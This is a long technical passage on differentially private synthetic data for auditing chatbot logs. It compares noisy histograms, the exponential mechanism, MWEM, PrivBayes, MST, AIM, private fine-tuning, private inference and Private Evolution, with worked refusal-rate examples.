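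### Why no repair works for every dataset

Better processing can reduce these biases but cannot always remove them. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2021) proved this in *An Uncertainty Principle is a Price of Privacy-Preserving Microdata* for any private algorithm that must output records and so cannot output negative counts. Most of them worked at the US Census Bureau. Outside users of an early Bureau prototype had found that its synthetic records were sometimes much less accurate than the noisy counts they were generated from.

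Their theorem concerns k separate cells and their total. If negative answers are allowed, Laplace noise can give every cell and the total an expected squared error of 8/ε². If negative answers are not allowed, keeping the cells that accurate can multiply the squared error of the total by a factor on the order of k², while keeping the total accurate can multiply the squared error of some cells by about log²(k). The provider in the running example already knows the total number of users, but the same trade-off arises for any group whose size it has not published.

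The conflict arises in datasets where one cell has about log(k)/ε users and all the others are empty. With a million cells and ε = 1, that is about 14 people who share a pattern. When every cell has many users, negative counts are rare and the problem disappears.

Abowd and colleagues also measured the effect of ruling out negative counts on 15 real tables from a census survey, each with 216 combinations of race and Hispanic origin, at epsilon = 0.5. A common method, which picks the nonnegative counts that fit the noisy ones most closely, had a typical error of 17 to 24 people in the total, compared with about 10 when negatives were allowed. Their own method reduced this to between 10 and 11 by identifying the cells that are probably empty and using the sum of their noisy counts, including negatives, as an extra measurement. However, ruling out negatives reduced the combined squared error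 of the individual cells by a factor of at least eight.

They advise publishing the unprocessed noisy counts alongside the records. This does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because the noise already protects those counts. *Bias and Variance of Post-processing in Differential Privacy* (2020) supports the approach by showing that adjusting noisy counts to satisfy known totals introduces no bias as long as the counts are allowed to stay negative. In the example with 3,000 patterns, an auditor who added up the unprocessed counts would find a refusal rate of 5% in both groups, give or take 0.6 percentage points for those who write in other languages. The auditor could still use the synthetic records to develop and test software that expects ordinary rows.

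### When this method is good enough

Ponomareva and colleagues recommend noisy histograms when the number of cells is far smaller than the number of users or the number of questions, whichever is larger. The 20-field table has slightly more cells than users, so it meets this condition only if auditors have far more than a million questions. A 10-field table meets it easily, since its 1,024 cells average almost 1,000 users each. The noise in answers to broad questions has a standard deviation of 32 users, and removing negative counts can add at most about 512 records, or 0.05% of the total.

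A test on Californian census data in *Bayesian Nonparametric Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) fits this advice. Noisy histograms with 300 cells preserved the main features of the data well, which the paper attributes to a sample large enough that most cell counts were much bigger than the noise. Ghazi, Guzmán and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Private Synthetic Data Generation*, still list this simple method's error rate as the best known when the number of possible patterns is small.

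A provider with a million users could therefore use a noisy histogram for about ten fields and questions about large groups. For more fields, it could publish several small tables, splitting epsilon between them, or add noise directly to the answers to a list of named questions. Either way, it has to decide in advance what the release should measure well. Dwork and colleagues proved that a one-time release requires some choice of this kind. They showed that when questions may apply a different yes/no test to each record, no ε-differentially private release can answer most of them unless the number of records grows exponentially with the number of fields.

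## Selecting a dataset with the exponential mechanism

With 40 fields, the noisy histogram has 1.1 trillion cells, and their combined noise is too large for it to answer any broad question usefully. But an auditor rarely needs every cell to be accurate. If the auditor names 1,000 averages in advance, the provider can look for a synthetic dataset that matches the real one on those averages and ignore everything else.

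The provider needs a private way to choose a dataset from a list. Publishing the best match isn't private, because the best match may change when one person's records are removed from the logs. There is also no obvious way to add noise to the best match, since a dataset is not a number.

### Choosing from a list

In *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, McSherry and Talwar (2007) introduced a general method for such choices, now called the exponential mechanism. They were interested in settings such as auctions, where people might lie to influence the result. Adding noise to the price works poorly there, because a price slightly above the highest bid sells nothing.

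The provider first lists the possible outputs without looking at the data. It then gives each output r a score u(D, r), which is higher the better r suits the dataset D. The sensitivity Δ is the most that the score of any one output can change between neighbouring datasets. The mechanism picks r with probability proportional to

exp(ε × u(D, r) / (2Δ)).

For example, a small provider wants to publish the topic on which its system refused the most users, at epsilon = 1. Each topic's score is the number of users refused on it, so the sensitivity is 1. The last column shows the probabilities after removing one user whom the system refused only on a medical question.

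| Topic | Users refused | Probability | Probability without that user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 30 | 72.7% | 61.8% |
| Legal | 28 | 26.8% | 37.5% |
| Financial | 20 | 0.5% | 0.7% |

No probability changes by more than a factor of 1.4, well within the limit of 2.718. The mechanism selects the wrong topic more than a quarter of the time, but only because the counts are so close. With a thousand times as many refusals on each topic, it would select medical questions almost every time.

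The same user may have been refused on all three topics, so the provider would need Laplace noise of scale 3 to publish all three counts. The exponential mechanism avoids this because it publishes only the name of the topic it selects, and its sensitivity depends on how much one user can change any single score.

The privacy proof limits how much one user can change the probability of any output. Adding or removing a user changes each score by at most Δ, so it changes each exponential weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The sum of all the weights also changes by at most that factor. An output's probability is its weight divided by the sum, so it changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2) × e^(ε/2) = e^ε. The formula includes the 2 because the weight and the sum can change in opposite directions. The same limit holds for any set of outputs, since the set's probability is the sum of its outputs'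 probabilities.

The accuracy bound is just as short. If an output scores at least c below the best one, its weight is at most e^(−εc/(2Δ)) times the best weight. With N outputs on the list, the chance of picking any output that bad is at most N × e^(−εc/(2Δ)). Setting this equal to a small failure probability β gives the following guarantee. With probability at least 1 − β, the chosen output's score falls short of the best by at most

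(2Δ/ε) × ln(N/β).

The loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. Squaring that number roughly doubles the loss, so the list of possible outputs can be extremely long.

### Every small dataset as a candidate

*A Learning Theory Approach to Non-Interactive Database Privacy* (Blum, Ligett and Roth, 2008) applies this mechanism to a list of synthetic datasets. The provider fixes a size m, and the candidates are all possible datasets with m records. With 40 yes/no fields, each candidate consists of 40m answers, so there are 2^(40m) candidates. The list depends only on the fields and on m, not on the logs.

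To score a candidate, the provider needs to know what the auditors will measure. An auditor's model is any function with values between 0 and 1 that an auditor applies to each record and then averages. It might be a yes/no question about three fields, a classifier that estimates the probability of harm, or the audited system's own decision rule. The declared class is the set of models that the auditors name before the release.

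For each model in the declared class, the provider computes the average over the real records and the average over the candidate's records. The candidate's score is the negative of the largest gap between the two averages. Suppose the class has only two models, the share of users refused and the share who asked about a medical problem. If the real shares are 5% and 23% and a candidate's are 6% and 20%, the gaps are 1 and 3 percentage points, and the score is −0.03.

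The provider can't start the mechanism until it has the class, because it needs the class to compute the largest gap. Adding a model afterwards could change every candidate's score. The auditors therefore have to hand over every model beforehand, in a form the provider can run on both real and artificial records. The method gives no guarantee for models outside the class, including any that an auditor thinks of after seeing the release.

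With 1,000,000 users, the score's sensitivity is one millionth, the same as for a single average, because the largest gap can't change by more than the averages do. The number of models in the class doesn't affect this. At epsilon = 1, a candidate's weight is exp(−500,000 × its largest gap), so increasing the gap by one percentage point makes the candidate e^5,000 times less likely. The penalty has to be this steep because inaccurate candidates vastly outnumber accurate ones.

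### Why the chosen dataset is accurate

The accuracy argument first shows that at least one candidate dataset matches the real data well, and then that the mechanism selects one nearly as good.

To see that a good candidate exists, imagine drawing m records at random from the real table. For a single model, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples, says that the sample average misses the real average by more than a with probability at most 2e^(−2ma²). With k models in the class, the chance that the sample misses on any of them is at most 2k × e^(−2ma²). This is below 1 as soon as m exceeds

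ln(2k) / (2a²).

If a random sample of a given size has any chance of being accurate to within an error of a on every model, then at least one dataset of that size is that accurate. The required size depends on the number of models and the desired accuracy, but not on the number of users.

The provider never publishes this sample, which would consist of real users' records. The sample is used only to prove that the list contains a good candidate. The mechanism selects from datasets made up of any possible records, real or not, and no single user has much effect on which dataset is selected.

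The accuracy bound for the exponential mechanism then supplies the second part. There are 2^(dm) candidates with d fields, and the sensitivity is 1/n with n users. With probability at least 1 − β, the chosen dataset's largest error over the whole class is at most

a + (2/(εn)) × (dm × ln 2 + ln(1/β)).

This accuracy guarantee is uniform, meaning that it holds simultaneously for every model in the declared class. An auditor can therefore pick the most alarming of the k results without weakening the guarantee.

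The choice of m involves a trade-off. A large dataset can match the real averages more closely, but it also lengthens the list of candidates, so the mechanism loses more in choosing among them. The best balance makes the total error about

1.5 × (2 × ln(2k) × d × ln 2 / (εn))^(1/3),

plus a negligible term for β. This is the cube-root rate. To halve the error, the provider needs eight times as many users, whereas ordinary random sampling would need only four times as many records. Epsilon and the number of users appear only as a product, so raising epsilon from 1 to 10 helps exactly as much as having ten times as many users.

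Blum and colleagues state their result in terms of the class's VC dimension rather than the number of models. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of records that the class can divide into "yes" and "no" in every possible way. It is never more than the base-2 logarithm of the number of models, and it can be far smaller. For example, the models "is the account between x and y days old?", for every x and y, have a VC dimension of only 2, however many ranges there are, because no range can include the youngest and oldest of three accounts but exclude the middle one. In a later, longer version of the paper, they give the error as proportional to the cube root of vd/(εn), where v is the VC dimension and d is the number of fields. Auditors can therefore declare a very large class with little added error if its models all have the same simple form.

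### The bound with 40 fields

In the large version of the running example, with 1,000,000 users, 40 fields, 1,000 models and epsilon = 1, the best choice is a dataset of about 676 records. Some dataset of that size is accurate to within 7.5 percentage points on all 1,000 models. With 95% probability, the mechanism adds at most another 3.7 points of error, so the bound on the largest error is about 11 percentage points. With 10,000,000 users, the bound is about 5 percentage points.

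That is much better than the noisy histogram, but it would not satisfy many auditors. If 5% of users were refused, the share in the synthetic data could be anywhere from 0% to 16% and still be within the guarantee. Guaranteeing an error of at most one percentage point would take about 1.4 billion users. The actual error may well be smaller than the bound, but an auditor could not rely on that.

With 20 fields, the bound falls only to 9 percentage points. The histogram is far more accurate in this case, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points for a broad share. But adding fields quickly ruins the histogram's accuracy, while doubling their number raises the Blum, Ligett and Roth bound by only 26%.

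A dataset of 676 records can also represent shares only in steps of about 0.15 percentage points, so a harm that affects one user in 10,000 either disappears or looks at least 14 times as common as it is. Copying every record 1,479 times would bring the table to about a million rows but would not make those steps any smaller.

### Noisy answers as an alternative

A provider that knows the 1,000 models can also skip the synthetic dataset and publish the 1,000 real averages with Laplace noise. One user might change every average by one millionth, so the sensitivity of the list is 1,000 millionths, or 0.001. At epsilon = 1, the noise scale is also 0.001. Each answer is off by 0.1 percentage points on average, and with 95% probability, all 1,000 errors are below one percentage point.

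So the guaranteed error of noisy answers is about one eleventh that of the synthetic dataset, and the provider can compute the answers in moments. Auditors with a short, fixed list of models should ask for noisy answers instead of synthetic data. For example, a list might contain only 820 averages: the share of "yes" answers in each of the 40 fields, and the share of people who answered "yes" to both fields in each of the 780 pairs.

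Auditors who also want rows can get them from the noisy answers. Ghazi and colleagues describe how to search for the distribution of records whose averages come closest to those answers. If every noisy answer is within one percentage point of the truth, the best-fitting distribution must also match every answer to within one point, because the real data does. Its averages are therefore within two points of the real ones. The search uses only the noisy answers, so it causes no further privacy loss, but it can be slow when the models involve many overlapping fields.

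Noisy answers lose their advantage as the list grows, because Laplace noise grows in proportion to the number of models. *Overcoming the Randomness-Utility Trade-off in Answering Differentially Private Linear Queries* (2026) gives a method that removes a logarithmic factor from the largest error, which is the best possible guarantee for datasets of any size, but the error still grows in proportion to the number of models. The synthetic dataset's error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of that number.

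The following figures are for 1,000,000 users, 40 fields and epsilon = 1. They bound the largest error over the whole list, in percentage points, with 95% probability.

| Number of models | Laplace answers | Gaussian answers | Blum, Ligett and Roth dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.07 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 12 | 0.25 | 12 |
| 100,000 | Over 100 | 0.9 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | Over 100 | 3 | 14 |

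Laplace answers and the synthetic dataset have the same error at about 10,000 models. At 1,000,000 models, the average Laplace answer is off by 100 percentage points, while the error bound for the synthetic dataset is still about 14 percentage points. Lists can easily get nearly that long. Asking, for every group of up to five fields, what share of users answered "yes" to all fields in the group takes 760,098 models.

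### What Gaussian noise changes

The Gaussian column assumes the weaker guarantee of (ε, δ)-differential privacy, with the delta of 0.00000025 suggested earlier. Gaussian noise can't satisfy the stricter definition, because the tails of its bell curve fall so quickly that the ratio between the probabilities under two neighbouring datasets has no upper limit. But very large ratios occur only far out in the tails, and delta allows for these rare cases.

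In return, the provider can use a smaller measure of sensitivity. Laplace noise depends on the sum of the changes that one user can cause, while Gaussian noise depends on the square root of the sum of their squares. For k averages, this lowers the sensitivity from k/n to √k/n, or from 1 to 0.001 with 1,000,000 models. A standard formula multiplies the lower sensitivity by √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, about 5.6 here, so each answer gets noise with a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points.

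Accepting a small delta therefore moves the break-even point with the Blum, Ligett and Roth bound from about 10,000 models to about 20 million. This comparison somewhat favors noisy answers, since other ways of making synthetic data also become more accurate under (ε, δ)-differential privacy. A fairer comparison uses the error rates that Ghazi and colleagues list for both kinds of privacy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, synthetic data becomes more accurate than noisy answers at about n^(2/3) models under the stricter definition and at about n models under the weaker one. With 1,000,000 users, that is 10,000 and 1,000,000 models, respectively.

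Before asking for synthetic data, auditors should count their models and find out which definition of differential privacy the provider uses. With 100,000 models, a synthetic dataset is justified under the stricter definition, but under the weaker one the provider could answer the query for each model directly to within a percentage point.

### A faster rate than the cube root

For many years, the cube-root rate was the best known for large classes under the stricter definition. Nikolov and Ullman (2021), in *Open Problem - Optimal Query Release for Pure Differential Privacy*, conjectured that a square root was possible, with an error proportional to

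√(log(k) × log(T) / (εn)),

where T is the number of possible records. A known lower bound rules out anything better in general. At this rate, halving the error takes four times as many users instead of eight.

*Pure-DP Statistical Query Release at the Conjectured Square-Root Rate* (Fitzsimons, 2026) proved the conjecture in July, and a computer has checked the proof. In November, *Pure Differentially Private Query Release via Laplace Input Smoothing* (Zou, 2026) reached the same rate with a much faster algorithm that outputs a synthetic distribution of records. Both methods build the distribution over many rounds. In each round, the exponential mechanism picks a model for which the current distribution is badly wrong.

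These results don't yet give the provider in the example a better guarantee. For 1,000,000 users and 1,000 models, the formula gives an error of about 1.5 percentage points before its constant factor is included. Fitzsimons proves a constant of about 350, which puts the bound above 100 percentage points. With that constant, the new bound would be lower than the older cube-root bound only for datasets with far more records than there are people on Earth. Zou proves that a constant exists but does not give its value. The true error may be much closer to 1.5 points, but the published theorems don't guarantee that for a dataset of this size.

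### Why nobody can run the exact method

Blum and colleagues warn that their algorithm is "not necessarily efficient". Computing the probabilities directly is infeasible because the provider would have to score every candidate dataset. A dataset of 676 records with 40 yes/no fields contains 27,040 answers, so there are 2^27,040 candidates, a number with more than 8,000 digits. A computer that had scored a trillion candidates per second since the Big Bang would have finished about 4 × 10^29, a 30-digit number.

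Scaling the problem down doesn't help enough. With 10 fields and 50 records, there are still 2^500 candidate datasets, and a noisy histogram already works well for 10 fields.

If a provider scored only a few million candidates, chosen at random before looking at the logs, the selection would still be private, but almost certainly none of the candidates would resemble the real table. Privacy would hold because the shorter list would not depend on the data. The candidates would be poor matches because in a typical random one, about half the records have "yes" in each field. The proof that the full list contains a good candidate does not extend to a random sample of it.

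If the provider searches for an accurate candidate and publishes the best one it finds, the result might be accurate, but the privacy proof doesn't cover it. The proof relies on the exponential mechanism's exact probabilities, and a search guided by the real data doesn't follow them. Some algorithms can draw from a complicated distribution by taking many small random steps, but if the provider stops one too early, the probabilities may be wrong by an unknown amount. Cryptographic results also suggest that no shortcut can work for every class.

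Zou's algorithm avoids listing datasets, but it still keeps a weight for every possible record. With 40 fields and 1,000 models, Zou's stated running time is roughly 10^20 steps, ignoring constant factors. With 20 fields, it is about a million times shorter.

The exponential mechanism is fast when the list of candidates is short. Suppose a provider uses it to choose which of the 780 pairs of fields to measure next, and one user can change any pair's score by at most 1. At epsilon = 1, the chosen pair's score is within about 20 of the best score with 95% probability. Practical synthesizers use the mechanism for small choices like this one and build the dataset from the resulting measurements.

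## Synthesizers used in practice for tables and conversations

Practical synthesizers don't score whole datasets. They measure a limited number of statistics with noise and then generate artificial records that fit the measurements. For tables, Ponomareva and colleagues describe most of these methods as variations on one procedure, often called select–measure–generate:

1. Select a few marginals. A marginal is a table of counts for every combination of values of a few fields, so the marginal for two yes/no fields has four cells.
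2. Measure the selected marginals by adding Laplace or Gaussian noise to each count.
3. Fit a probability distribution over all possible records to the noisy counts.
4. If the method works in rounds, use the fitted distribution to help select the next marginal, and measure again.
5. Generate records by drawing them from the final distribution.

Only selecting and measuring use the privacy budget, so the provider can spend as much computing time on fitting and generating as it likes.

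Fitting can take a lot of computing time, because 40 yes/no fields allow 1.1 trillion possible records. Private-PGM avoids listing them by storing the distribution as a network that directly links only the fields measured together. It finds the distribution that best matches all the noisy counts at once. Winning entries in NIST's 2018 and 2020 privacy competitions used it. But if the measured marginals link most fields to each other, the network becomes too large to compute. Faster tools only check that neighbouring marginals agree. Their fitted marginals may not match any possible dataset, and the final repair step can add an unknown amount of error.

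A fitted distribution can also produce impossible records, such as a user who asked no medical questions but had one refused. Deleting these records biases the remaining data in ways that are hard to measure. Private-PGM can instead rule out impossible combinations during the fit, which works best when each rule involves only a few fields.

### MWEM

MWEM (multiplicative weights with the exponential mechanism) starts from the auditors' declared class and gives every possible record the same weight. It then repeats three steps. The exponential mechanism picks a model from the class whose average under the current weights is far from its real average. The provider measures that real average with added noise. MWEM then raises or lowers the weights of the records that count towards the average, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

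Suppose the system refused 5% of users. With equal weights, records with a refusal make up half the total weight, so the modelled share is 50%. Multiplying their weights by e^(−0.5), or 0.61, lowers the share to 38%. Later rounds can lower it further or correct other averages.

The rounds share the privacy budget. With 20 rounds and a total epsilon of 1 split evenly between picking and measuring, each step gets an epsilon of 1/40. The noise in each measured count then averages 40 users. If the class has 1,000 models, there is a 95% probability that the error of the model picked in a given round is within about 800 users, or 0.08 percentage points, of the largest error. More rounds correct more averages but make each measurement noisier.

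MWEM keeps the averages it measures and assumes as little as possible about everything else. If no model in the class involves a relation between fields, MWEM does not move away from equal weights to reproduce it.

Ponomareva and colleagues list the best error bounds proved for private synthetic tables, and MWEM is the only one of the four methods described here on that list. Its guarantee is uniform over the declared class and has the same cube-root rate as the Blum, Ligett and Roth method. For 1,000,000 users, 20 fields, 1,000 models and epsilon = 1, the formula gives an error of about 4.6 percentage points before its constant factor. Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of users instead.

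The provider can store the million or so weights that 20 fields require. With 40 fields, the weights would take up about 9 terabytes, and MWEM would have to update all of them in every round. MWEM can split the fields into separate groups, such as two groups of 20, but then the declared class cannot include any model that uses fields from both groups. If language were in one group and refusals in the other, the synthetic data could not show whether they were related.

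### PrivBayes and MST

PrivBayes and MST use part of the privacy budget to find the strongest relationships in the data, then generate synthetic data designed to preserve them. Neither method uses the auditors' list of models.

PrivBayes builds a Bayesian network by putting the fields in order and picking a few earlier fields, called parents, for each one. It then measures each field together with its parents and generates records one field at a time. For example, it might generate the refusal field from the user's language and whether they asked a medical question. This assumes that, given these parents, the other earlier fields don't help predict refusals. If the system also refuses users in one country more often, and neither parent explains the difference, the synthetic data won't reproduce it. With a larger privacy budget, PrivBayes can measure more or larger marginals.

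MST, short for maximum spanning tree, measures each field on its own and then just enough pairs of fields to connect them all in a tree. It chooses the pairs with the strongest relations. With 40 fields, the tree has 39 pairs, and MST estimates the other 741 from the paths through the tree instead of measuring them. Suppose the tree links language to refusals and refusals to medical questions, and both correlations are 0.5. The synthetic data will then have a correlation of about 0.25 between language and medical questions, even if the two are uncorrelated in the logs.

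For a million users, this matters more than the noise. MST measures 79 marginals for 40 fields. If the provider used the whole privacy budget to measure them with Gaussian noise, at epsilon = 1 and the delta of 0.00000025 used earlier, the noise in each count would have a standard deviation of about 50 users. The true figure is somewhat higher because finding the tree uses part of the budget. Neither method has a proven limit on the error for an auditor's model.

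### How a relation among three fields disappears

Suppose 20% of users write in a language other than English and, independently, 20% ask a medical question. The system refuses 5% of all users, but the rate depends on the combination of the two fields:

| Group | Users | Refusal rate in the logs | Refusal rate in the synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other language, medical question | 40,000 | 21% | 5% |
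| Other language, no medical question | 160,000 | 1% | 5% |
| English, medical question | 160,000 | 1% | 5% |
| English, no medical question | 640,000 | 6% | 5% |

In the logs, the refusal rate is 5% whether or not people write in English, and 5% whether or not they ask a medical question. All three pairs of fields (language, medical question and refusal) look unrelated, so a synthesizer that measures only pairs will generate three unrelated fields. The worst-treated group has 8,400 refused users in the logs but only 2,000 in the synthetic data. A larger epsilon would not help, because the error remains even when the synthesizer adds no noise.

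PrivBayes would keep this relation if it picked both language and medical questions as parents of the refusal field. The provider could also measure all 9,880 groups of three fields. With Gaussian noise at the same epsilon and delta as before, the noise in each count would have a standard deviation of about 550 users, and the 21% rate would be accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points. However, these marginals link every field to every other, so Private-PGM could not fit one distribution to them. The provider could still publish the noisy counts, and auditors could calculate the refusal rate from them.

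### AIM

AIM, short for adaptive and iterative mechanism, uses a stated workload, which is a list of marginals that the data should reproduce well. This works like a declared class that contains only marginals. AIM starts by measuring single fields. In each round, it then gives every candidate marginal a score:

w × (total error − 0.8 × σ × number of cells).

Here, w is the marginal's importance in the workload, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise that AIM would add to each count. The total error is the sum of the differences between the real counts and the counts under the current fitted distribution. The second term is the total error that the noise would cause on average, so the score estimates how much measuring the marginal would improve the fit. The exponential mechanism picks a marginal with a high score, then AIM measures it with Gaussian noise and refits the distribution.

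In the example above, the fitted distribution is wrong by 6,400 users in each of the eight cells of the marginal for language, medical questions and refusals, or 51,200 in total. If σ is 50 users and w is 1, the penalty for noise is only 320, so AIM would probably measure this marginal early. But a five-field marginal has 32 cells and a penalty of 1,280, so AIM would gain nothing from measuring it if the current error were 1,200.

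AIM can measure the three-field marginal only if the workload covers it. With a workload of pairs, the synthetic data would lose the relation, as in the table above. Auditors who suspect that a combination of fields matters should therefore ask the provider to include it in the workload. Even then, the combination may go unmeasured, because AIM excludes any marginal that would make the fitted network too large.

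If a measurement barely improves the fit, AIM gives later rounds more of the budget, which reduces the noise and makes larger marginals worth measuring. No theorem guarantees in advance how accurate the result will be for every marginal in the workload. Error bounds exist for individual marginals, but they depend on what a particular run measured.

| Method | Statistics it measures | What it assumes away | Accuracy proved in advance |
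|---|---|---|---|
| MWEM | Averages from the declared class, worst first | Relations that the measured averages do not reveal | Uniform over the class |
| PrivBayes | Each field with its parents | Any further link to earlier fields | None for auditors' models |
| MST | Single fields and a tree of pairs | Direct links outside the tree | None for auditors' models |
| AIM | Marginals chosen for a workload | Relations that its marginals do not reveal | None for the whole workload |

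### Current results for tables

AIM is still the leading method for tables. Ponomareva and colleagues report that it outperformed the other synthesizers in a 2025 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, although the benchmark left out synthesizers based on language models. In a separate 2025 comparison by Afonja and colleagues, AIM did significantly better than a language model fine-tuned to write table rows.

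Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) report the most recent measurements of AIM's accuracy in *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data*. They ran AIM on four standard datasets with epsilon set to 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. For each marginal, they calculated the largest error in any share an analyst could read from it. These errors averaged 0.35 percentage points for single fields, 2.2 for pairs and 5.6 for groups of three. AIM measured about 40 marginals per run and took under seven minutes on average.

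AIM combines the exponential mechanism with Gaussian noise, and the usual way of adding up their privacy losses overstates the total. Ganev and colleagues also derived a tighter calculation, which allows less noise at the same epsilon. It reduced the errors by about 3%, with the error for pairs falling from 2.24 to 2.16 points. Choosing the right marginals probably matters more than this tighter accounting.

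The error grows when the provider must also divide numbers into ranges and find the possible values of open-ended fields privately. Ganev and colleagues used 10% of the privacy budget for this preparation, and the error for groups of three fields rose to about 7.5 points. Results improved for datasets with mostly categorical fields and worsened for those with mostly numerical ones. A log table of yes/no fields avoids most of this problem.

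Neural networks might eventually capture relations among many fields that marginals miss. Castellon and colleagues (2023), whose work Ponomareva and colleagues summarize, trained a small language model on table rows with differential privacy. It did worse than AIM on ordinary datasets but much better on two datasets with complex relations among many fields. Pretrained language models also encode facts about the world, such as that teenagers rarely have degrees. This may make the synthetic records more realistic, but it is risky in an audit because a relation in the records might come from pretraining instead of the provider's logs.

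### Coding conversations into fields

A provider can turn conversations into a table by having a classifier or language model answer the same questions about each one, such as what its topic is and whether the chatbot refused. The provider can then apply any of the methods above to the table. The table keeps only the information the questions cover, but auditors can state in advance which marginals of the answers they need.

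In *ACTG-ARL*, Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on 29,000 scientific abstracts and 240,000 clinical notes, at epsilon = 1 and 4. They used a language model to design eight fields for each dataset from a general description, without needing the private texts. The fields for the clinical notes included the medical specialty, the patient's age group and the outcome. They then prompted the model to code every text and used AIM to synthesize the resulting table. On the abstracts, AIM reproduced the distribution of the codes much more accurately than a language model trained with differential privacy to write them. They attribute this partly to the way such training uses privacy budget on every piece of text, including punctuation that reveals nothing.

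Errors in the coding carry over into the synthetic table. Hu and colleagues coded the abstracts five times and found nearly the same distribution each time, so the language model was consistent, but it could have made the same mistakes every time. If a classifier misses more refusals in Swahili than in English, the synthetic table will reproduce the false difference, and no accuracy guarantee for the table will reveal it. Before the release, the provider should have people check a sample of the codes in each language or group that the auditors plan to compare.

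### Fine-tuning a language model with private training

To release whole conversations, a provider can take a language model trained on public text, train it further on the private logs and have it write new ones. The usual private training method is DP-SGD. At each step, it calculates how each private text would change the model's parameters, shrinks any change above a fixed size, sums the changes and adds Gaussian noise. The total epsilon accounts for the privacy loss from all the steps. After training, the model can write any number of texts without increasing epsilon.

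Training only part of the model helps. Kurakin and Ponomareva (2024), in *Protecting users with differentially private synthetic training data*, fine-tuned a model with about 8 billion parameters on reviews and news articles. Training about 20 million additional parameters gave better results on Yelp reviews than training the whole model or only 41,000 parameters. The noise overwhelms what the model learns if too many parameters are trained, but the model can't learn enough with too few. Google has used this method to produce synthetic examples of unsafe content, which it then used to train a safety classifier for a model on mobile devices.

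Hu and colleagues combined fine-tuning with the coded table. AIM generates a row of codes, and a privately fine-tuned model with about 1 billion parameters writes a text to match. At epsilon = 1 and 4, the generated texts resembled the real ones more closely than texts from ordinary private fine-tuning did. In October 2026, Ganev and colleagues repeated the experiment on the abstracts with their tighter accounting. At epsilon = 1, this let them reduce the training noise by about 7%, and text quality improved consistently.

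However, the texts often contradicted their codes. On the abstracts, the generated text matched 66% of the requested codes without privacy and only 53% with it. Further training on synthetic examples raised the private figure close to the non-private one. Auditors who want counts should therefore use the synthetic table of codes where possible and treat the texts as illustrations.

Conversations pose another problem, because the fine-tuned model generates the chatbot's replies as well as the user's prompts. A refusal in a synthetic conversation therefore only imitates the audited system's behavior. If auditors can query the real system, they could send it the synthetic prompts and study its replies.

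### Private inference

Private inference uses a language model without training it. The provider puts private texts into many separate prompts, each asking the model for a similar text. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, scoring every possible next token. The provider combines the scores from all the prompts, uses them to draw one token at random, adds that token to every prompt and repeats.

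Bie and Syed (2025), in *Generating synthetic data with differentially private LLM inference*, point out that token sampling is already an exponential mechanism, because language models normally pick each token with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. If the provider limits how much any one text can change the combined scores, this randomness protects privacy.

Suppose the provider limits each prompt's scores to between −10 and 10 and averages them over 1,000 prompts. Removing one text changes the average for any token by at most 0.01. The exponential mechanism's formula then gives each token an epsilon of 0.02, so a text of 200 tokens has an epsilon of 4. Longer texts and additional texts from the same prompts raise the total. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that 1,000 private texts yield about 25 synthetic ones of 200 tokens each at epsilon = 10. At that rate, a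 million users with one conversation each would yield about 25,000 short texts, and an epsilon of 10 guarantees almost no privacy.

To use less of the privacy budget, Bie and Syed added a second model that sees only the synthetic text written so far. If its proposed token agrees well enough with the private prompts, the provider uses that token instead of making a private draw, which would use up some of the budget. This works well for predictable formatting.

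Bie and Syed tested the synthetic texts by giving them as examples to another language model classifying news articles. With only 1,000 private articles, the model's accuracy was 80.1% using examples from private inference and 68.1% using examples from private fine-tuning. Bie and Syed compared the methods at the same privacy level but did not state the epsilon. On a larger set of Yelp reviews, private inference performed much worse than the best fine-tuning method.

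### Private Evolution

In Private Evolution, a language model without access to the private data generates candidate texts. The private texts count as votes for the candidates closest to them in meaning. The provider adds noise to the vote counts, keeps the candidates with the most votes, and uses the model to generate variations of them for the next round. Each round of voting uses some of the privacy budget.

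*Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026) describes a version that protects whole users. Each text votes for its five nearest candidates, and the algorithm limits the size of each user's combined vote. In their main experiment, the Meta researchers used Yelp reviews and tweets, with 8,192 candidates and about 100 users voting in each round. A single round had an epsilon of 1.695 and a delta of 0.00001. They found that attackers using natural text learned much less from the votes than this epsilon allows.

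Private Evolution may miss rare events because noise can hide small vote counts. In that experiment, each user has at most one vote to divide among the candidates, so the average candidate gets at most about 0.012 votes. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, about eight times as much, so candidates stand out only if they are far more popular than average. More voters would help, but an unusual complaint could still get too few votes to compete with common requests. It also cannot be represented in the synthetic data if the language model never proposes a similar text.

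In Hu and colleagues' comparison at epsilon = 1 and 4, Private Evolution did worse than every fine-tuning method on both the abstracts and the clinical notes. Ponomareva and colleagues still prefer it for fewer than about 5,000 texts or for epsilon below 1, where fine-tuning works poorly. For more than about 10,000 texts, they recommend fine-tuning.

### No accuracy guarantee for text

All of these methods have a privacy proof, but the methods that generate text usually have no accuracy guarantee for an auditor's model. The theorems don't bound how far the refusal rate in the synthetic conversations can be from the real one, even if the auditor names that statistic before the release.

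Researchers mostly judge synthetic text by other measures. A common one is MAUVE, which groups real and synthetic texts by meaning and compares how many fall into each group. Two sets of conversations could score well because they cover the same topics in the same proportions, even if one contained twice as many refusals. Another common test trains a classifier on the synthetic text and checks its accuracy on real text. A classifier can learn to recognize harmful replies even if the synthetic text contains far too many or too few of them. A provider that releases synthetic conversations for an audit should therefore also release noisy counts of the main things auditors want to measure.

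### Use on real chatbot logs

Google has applied differential privacy to real chatbot conversations to produce summaries rather than synthetic records. Its system, *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), groups similar conversations with a private clustering algorithm and summarizes each group. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Urania counts the keywords in each group, adds noise to the counts and gives only the top keywords to a language model, which writes the summary. The model therefore can't copy a secret from a conversation.

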